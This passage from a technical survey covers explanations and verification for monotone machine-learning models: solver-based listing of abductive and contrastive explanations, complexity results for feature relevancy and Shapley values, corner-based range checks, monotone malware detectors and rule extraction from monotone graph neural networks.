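For the student with marks (10, 10, 5, 0) in the quiz, exam, homework and research project, a run might look like this:

| Solver call | Features marked free | Low corner | High corner | Explanation found | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Homework | (10, 10, 0, 0), A | (10, 10, 10, 0), A | Abductive: {quiz, exam} | Quiz or exam free |
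| 2 | Quiz, research | (0, 10, 5, 0), C | (10, 10, 5, 10), A | Contrastive: {quiz} | Quiz fixed |
| 3 | Exam, homework | (10, 0, 0, 0), E | (10, 10, 10, 0), A | Contrastive: {exam} | Exam fixed |
| 4 | No choice left | | | | |

The solver's choices are arbitrary, so another run could find the explanations in a different order. The three conditions contradict each other, so the algorithm stops at the fourth call. It always makes one call per explanation, plus one to confirm that the list is complete.

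The conditions prevent the algorithm from finding the same abductive explanation twice, because the solver must free at least one feature of every abductive explanation found so far, and deletion only frees more features. The same argument applies to contrastive explanations, with "free" and "fixed" exchanged.

The algorithm also finds every explanation. Suppose an abductive explanation E were missing from the list, and let the features in E be fixed and all others free. E does not contain any other abductive explanation, so every abductive explanation on the list has a free feature. E also shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, so each of these has a fixed feature. The solver could therefore still choose this assignment of fixed and free features, and the algorithm would not have stopped. By duality, a complete list of abductive explanations determines all the contrastive ones,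 and the same argument shows that no contrastive explanation is missing.

Each explanation requires solving an NP-complete problem, but Marques-Silva and colleagues argue that modern solvers can easily handle tens or hundreds of features and tens of thousands of explanations. The solver's problem contains only the conditions on the features, not the model itself, so a larger neural network slows the evaluations but not the solver. On the diabetes data, listing all the explanations of a prediction took 16.36 seconds on average, and all but 0.08 seconds of that was spent running the classifier.

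### Why faster duality algorithms do not contradict the hardness result

In each round, the solver works with lists in which every abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one. *On the Complexity of Dualization of Monotone Disjunctive Normal Forms* (Fredman and Khachiyan, 1996) gives an algorithm that decides in quasi-polynomial time whether two such lists are complete. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. If m is the combined size of the lists, the running time is at most m raised to a power that grows more slowly than log m.

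Gurvich and Khachiyan (1999) used this algorithm to list the minimal conditions that make a monotone Boolean function true together with those that make it false. Their method requires only evaluations of the function. Whether a set of fixed features is sufficient for a prediction is a monotone yes/no function of that set, and evaluating a monotone model twice determines the answer. The method can therefore also list abductive and contrastive explanations. Finding each new explanation takes quasi-polynomial time in the number of features and the number of explanations already found.

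This is consistent with the 2021 theorem, even though few complexity theorists expect an NP-complete problem to have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. The theorem concerns only one kind of explanation, while the duality method lists both kinds together. In the hardness proof, suppose that the formula has 30 variables and is unsatisfiable. The classifier then has exactly 30 abductive explanations, each a pair of features, with no feature in two pairs. A contrastive explanation must take one feature from each pair, so there are 2³⁰ of them, over a billion, and the number grows exponentially with the number of variables. The joint method takes moderate time per explanation and may find the 30 pairs quickly, but it must work through all the contrastive explanations before it can confirm that there is no 31st abductive one.

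If we can only run the model, this difficulty doesn't depend on P ≠ NP. Suppose a model with 60 features outputs 1 when at least one of 30 pairs is complete. Let T be a set with one feature from each pair, and change the model so that it also outputs 1 when every feature in T is present. This adds T to the abductive explanations of the all-present input. The two models differ only on the input where just the features in T are present, because adding any other feature completes a pair. To rule out an additional explanation, we would have to evaluate all 2³⁰ such inputs.

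The joint method is therefore efficient only when both lists are short. The solver-based algorithm also lists both kinds, so it has the same limitation, and its solver has no quasi-polynomial guarantee for each round.

### Is the feature in every explanation?

Often the question is whether one particular feature matters to a prediction. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, by Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), calls a feature necessary for a prediction if it is in every abductive explanation of that prediction, and relevant if it is in at least one.

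We can decide whether a feature t is necessary, meaning that every abductive explanation contains it, by running a single corner test with only t free. As noted earlier, if changing t alone can alter the prediction, then t belongs to every sufficient set. Conversely, if every abductive explanation contains t, then {t} is a minimal hitting set of them, so by the hitting-set duality changing t alone can alter the prediction.

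### Is the feature in any explanation?

Relevancy is much harder to decide, although it is often what an auditor needs to know. Suppose a lender approves any applicant who has a steady income, or who is a citizen and has a deposit. An applicant with all three is approved, and the abductive explanations are {income} and {citizenship, deposit}. If the deletion algorithm tests citizenship first, it returns {income}. Changing only the applicant's citizenship would not alter the decision. Both checks suggest that citizenship plays no part, yet among applicants with a deposit but no steady income, the lender approves citizens and rejects non-citizens.

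Testing citizenship last makes the deletion algorithm more likely to keep it, but the result still depends on the order of the other features. Huang and colleagues proved that deciding relevancy is NP-hard for monotone classifiers. They add a feature s to the classifier from the proof of the 2021 theorem. The new classifier outputs 1 if some pair is complete, or if s is present and the rewritten formula is true.

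With all features present, the pairs are explanations that do not contain s. An explanation that contains s cannot contain a pair, so it must give a satisfying assignment of the rewritten formula. Conversely, a satisfying assignment gives a sufficient set that contains s but no complete pair. Every explanation inside that set must contain s, since the set is not sufficient without it. So s is relevant exactly when the rewritten formula is satisfiable.

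If a protected attribute is relevant, a short proof is a set of features that is sufficient with the attribute and insufficient without it. This proves relevance because every abductive explanation inside the set must contain the attribute, and checking it takes at most four evaluations. No comparably short proof is known for showing that an attribute is irrelevant, which is what a lender would want to claim.

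Deciding whether a feature is relevant is hard even for perceptrons. For an input in which every feature is present, a feature is relevant exactly when the model depends on it. In a perceptron, a feature can have a positive weight and still never matter. Luxembourg's vote in the Council of the European Economic Community, from 1958, is an example. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one, and a proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote never made a difference because the other countries' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never total 11. Game theorists call such a voter a dummy. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2011 proof by Freixas and colleagues that identifying dummies is coNP-complete. The hard cases have very large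 weights. When the weights are small whole numbers, we can compute every total that the other voters can reach.

Huang and colleagues also give a solver-based algorithm for relevancy. In each round, the solver proposes a set that contains the feature t. The algorithm then responds in one of three ways:

- If the set is insufficient, it requires future sets to include at least one of the omitted features.
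- If the set is sufficient but removing t makes it insufficient, it stops and reports that t is relevant.
- If the set is sufficient even without t, it requires future sets to omit at least one of the other features.

For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if at least two of its first three features are present, and ignores the fourth. All four are present, and we ask whether the fourth is relevant. The insufficient sets eventually restrict the search to sets that contain at least two of the first three features. The sets that are sufficient without the fourth feature rule out every set that contains any two of those three. No set remains, so the fourth feature is irrelevant.

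They tested the algorithm on deep lattice networks, a monotone architecture built from interpolated lookup tables. For each of five datasets, they picked 200 predictions and one random feature per prediction:

| Dataset | Feature relevant | Average solver calls | Average evaluations | Average time (s) | Longest time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 61% | 65 | 98 | 8.31 | 40.4 |
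| Breast cancer | 45% | 20 | 30 | 1.93 | 5.4 |
| Heart disease | 35% | 54 | 80 | 6.67 | 31.5 |
| Nursery admissions | 45% | 13 | 30 | 1.77 | 4.3 |
| Pima diabetes | 74% | 13 | 22 | 1.41 | 3.7 |

Running the network took at least 97% of the time. The Pima data have eight features, so 128 sets contain a given feature, but the algorithm needed only 13 solver calls on average. These datasets are small, so the results do not show how the number of calls grows with hundreds of features. Huang and colleagues solved problems with 183 to 513 features, but for classifiers written as logical circuits, whose structure the solver can use directly. These problems took less than 25 seconds on average, and the slowest took almost 16 minutes.

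### What Shapley values measure

Many users want a number for each feature instead of a set. SHAP takes its numbers from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For a set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from the input and the others vary at random, independently of each other. The Shapley value of feature i is

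φᵢ = the average of v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B) over all orderings of the features,

where B is the set of features that come before i in the ordering.

We can calculate the Shapley values for the monotone function f = (x₁ and x₂) or x₃ at the input (1, 1, 0), using the probabilities in the previous table. With nothing fixed, the average output is 5/8. If x₃ comes first, fixing it to 0 lowers the average from 5/8 to 1/4, a contribution of −3/8. If it comes second, its contribution is −1/4, and if it comes last, it is 0. Each position is equally likely, so φ₃ is the mean of these three contributions, −5/24. The same calculation gives 7/24 for both x₁ and x₂.

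These Shapley values measure something different from relevancy. The only abductive explanation is {x₁, x₂}, so x₃ is irrelevant to this prediction, but its Shapley value is more than two thirds the size of the others in magnitude. The value is negative because a positive output is less likely when x₃ is absent than when it varies at random. An auditor therefore cannot treat a non-zero Shapley value as evidence that a feature belongs to some explanation of the prediction.

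### Why monotonicity does not make Shapley values easy

The three values add up to 9/24 = 3/8, which is the output for this input, 1, minus the average output, 5/8. The same identity holds for every model:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(input) − average output.

Anyone who can compute the Shapley values can therefore get the average output with one more evaluation. If every yes/no feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, multiplying the average by 2ⁿ gives the number of inputs with a positive output. In the example, this gives 8 × 5/8 = 5 such inputs.

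Counting these inputs is hard even for very simple monotone functions. A monotone 2-CNF formula is a list of conditions of the form "xᵢ or xⱼ", all of which must be true. Setting every variable to 1 always gives a solution, but counting all the solutions is #P-hard when the conditions share variables, as Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) note in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*. Computing exact Shapley values is therefore #P-hard for monotone models too.

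Van den Broeck and colleagues also prove the converse, that computing Shapley values is no harder than computing averages. Their proof uses random inputs in which each feature keeps its original value with probability z/(1 + z) and is otherwise drawn from its usual distribution. The average output multiplied by (1 + z)ⁿ is a polynomial in z, and the coefficient of zᵏ is the sum of v(S) over all sets S of k features. Computing the average for n + 1 different values of z gives enough equations to solve for the coefficients. Doing this once with feature i set to 1 and once with it set to 0 gives the sums needed to compute φᵢ. Shapley values are therefore tractable for exactly those models whose average output is tractable for every choice of independent feature probabilities.

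### Scores that add up, and decisions that do not

Whether a monotone model has tractable Shapley values often depends on which output we explain. Averages are easy to compute for a sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Applying a threshold or a curve to the sum usually destroys this advantage:

| Monotone model | Output with tractable values | Output with #P-hard values |
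|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Weighted sum | Yes/no decision, or logistic probability |
| Ensemble of trees | Sum of the trees' outputs | Weighted vote for a class |
| List of "xᵢ or xⱼ" conditions | Number of conditions met | Whether all the conditions are met |

The hardness result for the yes/no decisions of linear models follows from Barceló and colleagues' result on counting completions for perceptrons. A perceptron is also a weighted vote among single-split trees, so the same hardness holds for the second row. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved the logistic case for features that are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their result covers monotone logistic regression too, because reversing the features with negative weights makes any logistic regression monotone. A bank can avoid the problem by explaining the weighted sum instead of the probability calculated from it.

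*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) extends the tractable cases with linear-time algorithms for functions written as weighted lists of logical conditions. A monotone scorecard with interactions can take this form, for example with five points for a steady income and three more for having both a steady income and a deposit. If absent features count as 0, the Shapley values for an applicant with both are 6.5 for income and 1.5 for the deposit, because the two features share the interaction's three points equally. Single decision trees are tractable whether the output is a score or a class, because each input reaches exactly one leaf.

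Marzouk and colleagues study the computation of Shapley values when features depend on each other. Its difficulty depends on how v(S) treats the features outside S. The conditional version draws them from cases that match the input on S. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that this version is hard to compute even for a model that returns one feature. The interventional version draws the features outside S without regard to those in S. Marzouk and colleagues prove that it takes polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles that add up their outputs, including monotone models of these types. Their result covers features described by hidden Markov models, which represent dependence through unobserved states.

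They also study baseline SHAP, which replaces each missing feature with its value in one reference input, so v(S) involves no averaging. Computing it is still hard for neural networks with sigmoid activations. Their proof uses the dummy-voter problem, which also shows hardness for monotone perceptrons. If the input is all ones and the reference is all zeros, each contribution of a feature is the difference its vote makes to some coalition. No contribution is negative, so a feature's SHAP value is zero exactly when the feature is a dummy.

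### Estimating Shapley values by sampling

Computing exact Shapley values directly requires v(S) for all 2ⁿ sets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this as generally infeasible for more than 20 features. *Verified SHAP* (2026) seeks provable bounds on the exact values for neural networks. KernelSHAP, a common approximation method, is faster, but Marzouk and colleagues point out that it gives no formal guarantees.

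Plain sampling gives a statistical guarantee. We draw a random input and a random ordering of the features, then change the random input into the one we want to explain, one feature at a time in that order. The change in output at each step is an unbiased estimate of that feature's Shapley value. One pass estimates the values of all n features with n + 1 model evaluations.

With yes/no features and outputs, monotonicity reduces the number of passes required by the standard bound to a quarter. Changing a feature to 1 can never lower the output, and changing it to 0 can never raise it, so the sign of each Shapley value is known in advance and each estimate lies in a range of length 1 instead of 2. For 60 features, about 47,000 passes are enough to estimate all the values to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. That takes about 2.9 million evaluations, or three seconds at a million per second, compared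 with 120 for one abductive explanation.

Sampling cannot confirm that a protected attribute has no influence. If the attribute changes the output for only one applicant in a million, the estimate of its influence will almost certainly be 0, just as it would be for a model that ignores the attribute.

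## Verifying ranges, perturbations and extracted rules

Formal verification can prove how a model behaves throughout a region of inputs, for instance that a lender's model approves every applicant whose income and debt lie within certain limits. Sampling cannot prove this because it can miss a rare input. Verification is intractable in the worst case for an unrestricted neural network, but it can take only two evaluations for a monotone model, depending on the shape of the region.

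### The general problem is NP-complete

Katz and co-authors presented an early solver for such questions in *Reluplex* (2017). They tested it on networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and could analyse networks about ten times larger than existing methods could. They also claimed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network, given limits on its inputs and outputs, has a permitted input that produces a permitted output.

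The claim is correct, but the proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), a later version of their *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). One gap concerned the certificate for a "yes" answer. Katz and co-authors used the input itself as the certificate, without showing that a suitable input can always be written in polynomially many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLU units are active. Given this list, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a suitable input in polynomial time.

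The other gap was in the hardness proof, which translates a logical formula into a network. Features can take any value between 0 and 1, so the network needs a component that detects values other than 0 and 1. The original component also accepted values such as 1/2. Sälzer and Lange replace it with |x − 1/2|, which two ReLU units can compute and which reaches 1/2 only when x is 0 or 1.

With this component, one hidden layer is enough to make the problem hard. Take a formula with n variables and a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements such as "a is true" or "c is false". The network's output is

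Σᵢ |xᵢ − 1/2| − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sⱼ),

where sⱼ counts the true statements in condition j, using xᵢ for "variable i is true" and 1 − xᵢ for "variable i is false". The first sum is at most n/2, and equals n/2 only if every feature is 0 or 1. The second sum is 0 only if every sⱼ is at least 1. The output can therefore reach n/2 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem remains hard when every weight and bias is either zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number, whatever those two fixed numbers are. Most trained networks have both positive and negative weights, so their weights alone do not rule out the hard cases.

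### The exact range over a box

For a monotone model f with a numerical output, the low corner ℓ and the high corner u of a box give the exact range, from f(ℓ) to f(u), by the same argument as for the corner test. A continuous model also attains every value in between, as we can see by moving along the straight line from ℓ to u. The output can therefore fall between two limits a and b exactly when

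f(ℓ) ≤ b and f(u) ≥ a.

This takes two evaluations, however many features or layers the model has.

Suppose a student skipped the research project, and we know only that the quiz mark is between 8 and 10, the exam mark between 9 and 10, and the homework mark between 5 and 10. The lowest possible score is 2.4 + 5.4 + 0.5 = 8.3, and the highest is 10. The grade is therefore an A or a B, and both are possible.

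### Interval propagation

Many verification tools use interval propagation, which carries a lower and an upper bound for each unit through the network, one layer at a time. Suppose that the outputs hⱼ of one layer lie between lⱼ and uⱼ. For a unit in the next layer with weights wⱼ, bias b and a non-decreasing activation σ, the lower bound is

σ(Σ wⱼlⱼ over the non-negative weights + Σ wⱼuⱼ over the negative weights + b).

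Swapping lⱼ and uⱼ gives the upper bound. The method is fast and its bounds always contain the true range, but they are usually too wide because the method treats the units in a layer as if they could vary independently.

For example, a network with an input x between 0 and 1 might have two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, that both compute ReLU(x), and an output of 2h₁ − h₂. The output always equals x, so its true range is 0 to 1. Interval propagation combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and vice versa, which gives a range of −1 to 2. No input produces these combinations, since h₁ and h₂ are always equal.

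In a network with non-negative weights, the sum over negative weights disappears, so each lower bound depends only on the lower bounds in the layer below. Computing these bounds takes the same arithmetic as running the network on ℓ. By induction over the layers, every lower bound is the unit's actual value at ℓ, and every upper bound is its actual value at u. Interval propagation is therefore exact and takes two evaluations of the network.

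Monotonicity alone does not make interval propagation exact. The network 2h₁ − h₂ is monotone, but interval propagation gives a range three times as wide as the true one. Evaluating the network at the two corners still gives the exact range, because this method does not depend on how the network computes its output.

The guarantee for a ReLU network with non-negative weights still holds despite rounding errors. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the network as computed is still monotone, provided the computer always adds the terms in the same order.

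### How far an input can move

A robustness radius measures how much an input can change before the prediction might change. For an input v, it is the largest r for which every input x with

|xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ r for every feature i

has the same prediction as v. These inputs form a box around v, cut off at the minimum and maximum of each feature. Increasing r enlarges the box, so once the prediction is no longer constant, it stays that way. We can therefore find the radius by bisection, which means running the corner test halfway between a radius known to be safe and one known to be unsafe, and repeating.

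For the student with marks (10, 10, 5, 0) in the quiz, exam, homework and research project, an A is the highest grade, so only the low corner matters. A radius of 0 is safe and a radius of 10 is not, since all four marks could then be 0. Bisection continues like this:

| Radius tested | Low corner | Score and grade | The true radius is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (5, 5, 0, 0) | 4.5, D | 0 and 5 |
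| 2.5 | (7.5, 7.5, 2.5, 0) | 7, B | 0 and 2.5 |
| 1.25 | (8.75, 8.75, 3.75, 0) | 8.25, B | 0 and 1.25 |
| 0.625 | (9.375, 9.375, 4.375, 0) | 8.875, B | 0 and 0.625 |
| 0.3125 | (9.6875, 9.6875, 4.6875, 0) | 9.1875, A | 0.3125 and 0.625 |

Nine more evaluations narrow the radius to within 0.001. We can also calculate it directly here. If the quiz, exam and homework marks all fall by r, the score of 9.5 also falls by r, so the marks can each fall by 0.5 before the student loses the A. For an unrestricted network, every step of the bisection would require solving a coNP-complete problem.

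A single radius makes sense only if a one-unit change means roughly the same for every feature. When a loan applicant's income is measured in dollars and employment history in years, we can instead give each feature its own scale cᵢ and require |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ r·cᵢ. The region is still a box, so the same bisection works.

### Limits on the total change

The corner test works for any region that contains an input below all the others and an input above all the others. A box always does, but many other natural regions do not. Suppose we limit the total change,

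|x₁ − v₁| + … + |xₙ − vₙ| ≤ k,

instead of the change in each feature. There is no longer a lowest input, because lowering one feature further leaves less of the total for the rest.

The student's case is still easy because the score is a weighted sum whenever the research mark is low. If the marks fall by a total of k, the score drops most when the whole fall is in the exam, which has the largest weight. The student keeps the A as long as 9.5 − 0.6k is at least 9, so the marks can fall by a total of about 0.83. With the box, the three marks could fall by a total of 1.5, but only if none fell by more than 0.5.

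For networks, limiting the total change to the input can make verification hard again, even with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no negative weights. Suppose every feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the all-zeros input has a negative prediction. The problem is to decide whether a total change of k, a whole number, from that input can raise the output to the threshold.

Each hidden unit is a convex function of the input, meaning its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. A sum of such functions with non-negative weights is also convex, so it reaches its maximum over a region with flat sides at a vertex. The vertices here are the inputs with at most k features at 1 and the rest at 0. By monotonicity, we need only consider those with exactly k features at 1, so there is one candidate for each set of k features.

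Choosing the best set is the same problem as deciding whether changing at most k features can alter the prediction. The CLIQUE network from the section on smallest explanations shows that this problem is NP-hard for this kind of network.

The opposite question, whether a limited total change can make a positive prediction negative, is easy for these networks because answering it means minimising a convex function. Linear programming can find the minimum if we replace each equation h = max(0, z) with the two conditions h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Because no later weight is negative, minimising the output also pushes each h down to max(0, z). This works for any number of ReLU layers. For units that level off instead, such as min(1, z), the easy and hard directions are reversed.

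When the exact answer is too hard to compute, boxes can still give bounds. A total change of at most k never moves any feature by more than k, so the limit k is safe if the prediction is constant on the box with radius k. With n features, the total change inside a box with radius k/n is at most k, so a different prediction at one of its corners proves that the limit is unsafe. If neither condition holds, the corner test is inconclusive.

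A requirement that involves two outputs is similarly hard to verify over a box. Suppose a monotone network has two outputs, the sum of the features and the output of the CLIQUE network. Deciding whether the second can reach its threshold while the first stays at or below k is the same NP-hard problem.

### Malware that can only add features

If attackers can only increase features, the original input is the lowest point in the region they can reach. A monotone detector that flags the original will therefore flag every modified version, so we only need to test the original.

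Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to Windows programs in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. Attackers often disguise malware by adding harmless-looking content, such as calls to functions the program does not need. Removing suspicious content is harder, because the malware may stop working. The researchers started with an earlier detector's 13 feature categories and discarded those that attackers could easily change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. The remaining eight categories contained about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

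They also had to redesign some features. A valid signature from a trusted company suggests that a program is harmless. Attackers can remove a signature but not easily obtain one, so the researchers recorded the absence of each signature, which attackers can only increase. The earlier detector had a separate feature for each packer, a tool that hides a program's contents. Switching packers would have turned one feature off and another on, so the researchers merged them into a single feature that records whether a program uses any packer.

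The data came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and covered 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. A program counted as malware if at least four products flagged it. For each of five dates, the researchers trained boosted decision trees on 500,000 earlier scans and tested them on the next 40,000. On average, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of the malware with a false-positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary detector that used all the features caught 74.6% with a false-positive rate of 0.9%.

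Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. But the monotone detector also had fewer features, so the comparison does not show how much of the loss came from the monotonicity constraint.

Flagging a program when either the monotone or the ordinary detector flagged it removed most of the loss. One such combination caught 73% of the malware with a false-positive rate of 1.1%. The monotone detector by itself caught 56%, and these programs cannot escape detection by adding features. The other 17% might, because only the ordinary detector caught them.

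Microsoft cited this work when it described the monotone models it added to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018. The monotone models detected less malware overall than Microsoft's ordinary models, so the company ran both. Microsoft reported that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one monotone model blocked malware that its other models missed.

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same principle to records of what a program does as it runs. Each new line in the record can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious, so harmless activity cannot cancel earlier evidence.

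*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one after a suitable change of features. One can see why by using the robust detector's own verdict as the only feature. No permitted modification can change that verdict from malicious to harmless, so the feature can never decrease. In practice, it is hard to find features that have this property and still distinguish malware from ordinary programs.

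Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested monotone and non-monotone malware detectors on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained each detector on the first year's apps, updated it every month with 400 new labels, and reported results for the last 30 months. Their simulated attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. No attack succeeded against a monotone detector. For all but one of the non-monotone detectors, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector could disguise at least 95% of the malware it had caught. For the remaining one, the figure was 64.4%.

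The F1 score combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Without an attacker, the scores were:

| Type of detector | F1 without the constraint (%) | F1 when monotone (%) | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 22.8 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37.2 |
| Neural network, all weights non-negative | 37.5 | 13.1 | 64.9 |
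| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20.2 |

MalSets, the researchers' own detector, uses an unrestricted network to turn each of an app's features into a list of numbers, then takes the largest value in each position across all the features. Adding a feature cannot lower any of these maxima, so only the final layer needs non-negative weights. MalSets also reads feature names as text, so it can use names that first appeared after the training year.

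If a harmless app has all the features of a malicious one and some others, a monotone detector cannot flag the malicious app without also flagging the harmless one. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affected 32% of the malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it used all the available names.

The comparison changes when attackers respond to the detector. Herzog and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they disguised all the malware and included the disguised versions in the monthly updates. The best non-monotone detector then scored 36.7%, while MalSets still scored 38.4%. The guarantee does not cover attackers who remove malicious features or tamper with the training data.

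### Checking a rule with one run of a graph network

Monotonicity can also make it possible to express a network's behaviour as logical rules. A knowledge graph is a set of facts about entities, such as Author(Dostoevsky, The Idiot). Graph neural networks can learn to predict facts missing from the graph. They assign a list of numbers to each entity or related pair of entities, and each layer updates each list using the lists of neighbouring entities or pairs.

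In *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs* (2022), Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues study graph neural networks with non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations. These networks combine the neighbours' numbers by taking the maximum. The input has a 1 for each known fact and a 0 otherwise. Adding facts can only raise the input numbers or add neighbours, so it never removes a prediction.

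Suppose we want to know whether such a network follows this rule:

if x wrote y and x wrote z, and the user likes y, then recommend z.

A rule is sound for a network if the network predicts the rule's conclusion whenever a dataset contains its premises. There are infinitely many datasets, but one run of the network is enough to check a rule. To check the rule that Author(x, y), Author(x, z) and Likes(y) imply Recommend(z), we replace x, y and z with three made-up names, a, b and c, and give the network only the facts Author(a, b), Author(a, c) and Likes(b). The rule is sound exactly when the output includes Recommend(c).

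If the output does not include the rule's conclusion, this small dataset is a counterexample. If it does, the conclusion also follows in any dataset where the premises hold, for example with Dostoevsky, *Crime and Punishment* and *The Idiot*. Renaming a, b and c accordingly turns our three facts into facts from that dataset. The network treats all names alike, so it still recommends *The Idiot*, and adding the rest of the dataset cannot remove the recommendation. This is the corner test again, because setting the premises to 1 and every other fact to 0 gives the lowest input in which the premises hold.

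If y and z are the same book, renaming merges two vertices into one. The argument still holds if the network takes the maximum over neighbours, because duplicates do not change a maximum, but it can fail if the network adds them up. For instance, a network might recommend an author when two books by that author each contribute 1 to a sum with a threshold of 2. The test with two different names would succeed, but the rule would fail when y and z are the same book.

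*On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023), by Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, extends the theory to sums by allowing rules to state that two entities are different. The paper proves that every network of this kind has an equivalent finite set of rules, even though an entity can have any number of neighbours, and that an algorithm can compute this set. For example, if each liked book contributes 0.3 and the threshold is 1, four different liked books are enough and any more make no difference, so one rule with four books describes this behaviour. The paper leaves practical extraction methods to future work.

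### Extracting the rules

For networks that take the maximum, Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that a finite set of rules reproduces all of a network's predictions on every dataset. Information travels one step through the graph per layer, so a rule needs to cover only as many steps as the network has layers. For each number in an entity's list and each type of connection, the maximum comes from a single neighbour, which limits how many neighbours a rule must include. In principle, one can list all the rules within these limits and keep those that pass the one-run test.

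The number of candidate rules grows quickly, but one can skip many of them because adding premises to a rule that has passed gives only redundant rules. Tena Cucala and colleagues acknowledge that extracting every rule can take a lot of computation, and suggest that extracting a representative subset is usually feasible.

To find a rule for one prediction, we can run the deletion algorithm on the facts in the dataset instead of searching through candidate rules. This takes one evaluation per fact and leaves a minimal set of facts that produces the prediction. Replacing each name in that set with a variable gives a sound rule, because the last successful run already checked that the set produces the prediction, which is the test the rule must pass.

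Applying the rules once reproduces the network's output. Their conclusions cannot serve as new premises, so the rules cannot express, for example, that two cities are connected by a train journey with any number of changes.

Tena Cucala and colleagues report that their networks were competitive with DRUM and AnyBURL, two rule-learning systems, on standard knowledge-graph benchmarks. In *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025) extend the approach to a more common way of predicting links, in which a separate function scores each possible fact. They made both the network and the scoring function monotone, and found that the models performed well and yielded many sound rules.

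### Networks without the constraint

Ordinary training does not seem to produce networks with such rules, even when the data follow them. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) reports experiments on networks with unrestricted weights in which each node adds up its neighbours' numbers. Some of the datasets came from monotone rules, yet none of the trained networks had any sound rules of this kind. For every proposed rule, there was a dataset that satisfied the premises but for which the network did not predict the conclusion. Clamping the weights more strongly made more of the outputs monotone and produced more sound rules, but reduced accuracy.

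Averaging the neighbours' values can break monotonicity even if every weight is non-negative. If a reader's only known book is one they like, the average is 1, but adding three books with a value of 0 lowers it to 0.25. Extra facts can therefore remove a prediction, so running the model once on a rule's premises no longer proves that the rule is sound.

*Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025) identifies a restricted form of rule that can still be sound for these networks when their weights are non-negative. Requiring non-negative weights slightly improved performance on the datasets generated from monotone rules, but substantially reduced it on a dataset designed to penalise monotone behaviour.

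Some of the extracted rules had no premises, so the network predicted their conclusions whatever the data contained. On average, there were 2 such rules for the LUBM benchmark and 29 for FB237v1. These rules accurately describe what the networks had learned, though the researchers call them absurd. On three other datasets, the method found almost no sound rules, even though one of them, WN-sym, had been filled with facts that follow from monotone rules.

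## When the guarantees fail: models that are not monotone and features that depend on each other

The corner test assumes that the model is monotone and that its features can vary independently. If the model is not monotone, an explanation can be false. If the features depend on each other, the explanation is still true, but it can be longer than necessary.

### A dip between the corners

Suppose a model has one feature x, which ranges from 0 to 10, and approves every applicant except those with x within 0.1 of 5. A small ReLU network can compute this rule, since |x − 5| = ReLU(x − 5) + ReLU(5 − x). To explain the approval of an applicant with x = 8, the deletion algorithm frees x and runs the model at 0 and at 10. The model approves both, so the algorithm drops x and returns the empty set. An empty explanation means that the model approves every applicant, but it refuses one with x = 5.

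The mistake is easy to notice for that applicant because the model approves both corners but refuses the applicant, whereas a monotone model's prediction always lies between its predictions at the corners. Comparing both corners with κ(v), and not just with each other, therefore reveals some violations without extra computation. But for the applicant with x = 8, all three predictions agree, so the comparison reveals nothing wrong.

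Networks trained without a monotonicity constraint often violate monotonicity. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, trained ReLU networks on four datasets and used a solver to look for inputs that broke the expected order. In the car fuel-consumption data, for instance, a network should not predict more miles per gallon for a heavier car. For up to 50% of the cars, the solver found another input that violated such an expectation. The highest figure across the four datasets was 98%.

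Plotting the output against each feature separately can miss a violation of monotonicity. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, using a network trained with a penalty for non-monotone behaviour. For one person in the data, raising any one of the four features that should be monotone on its own never lowered the output, but lowering several of them together raised it.

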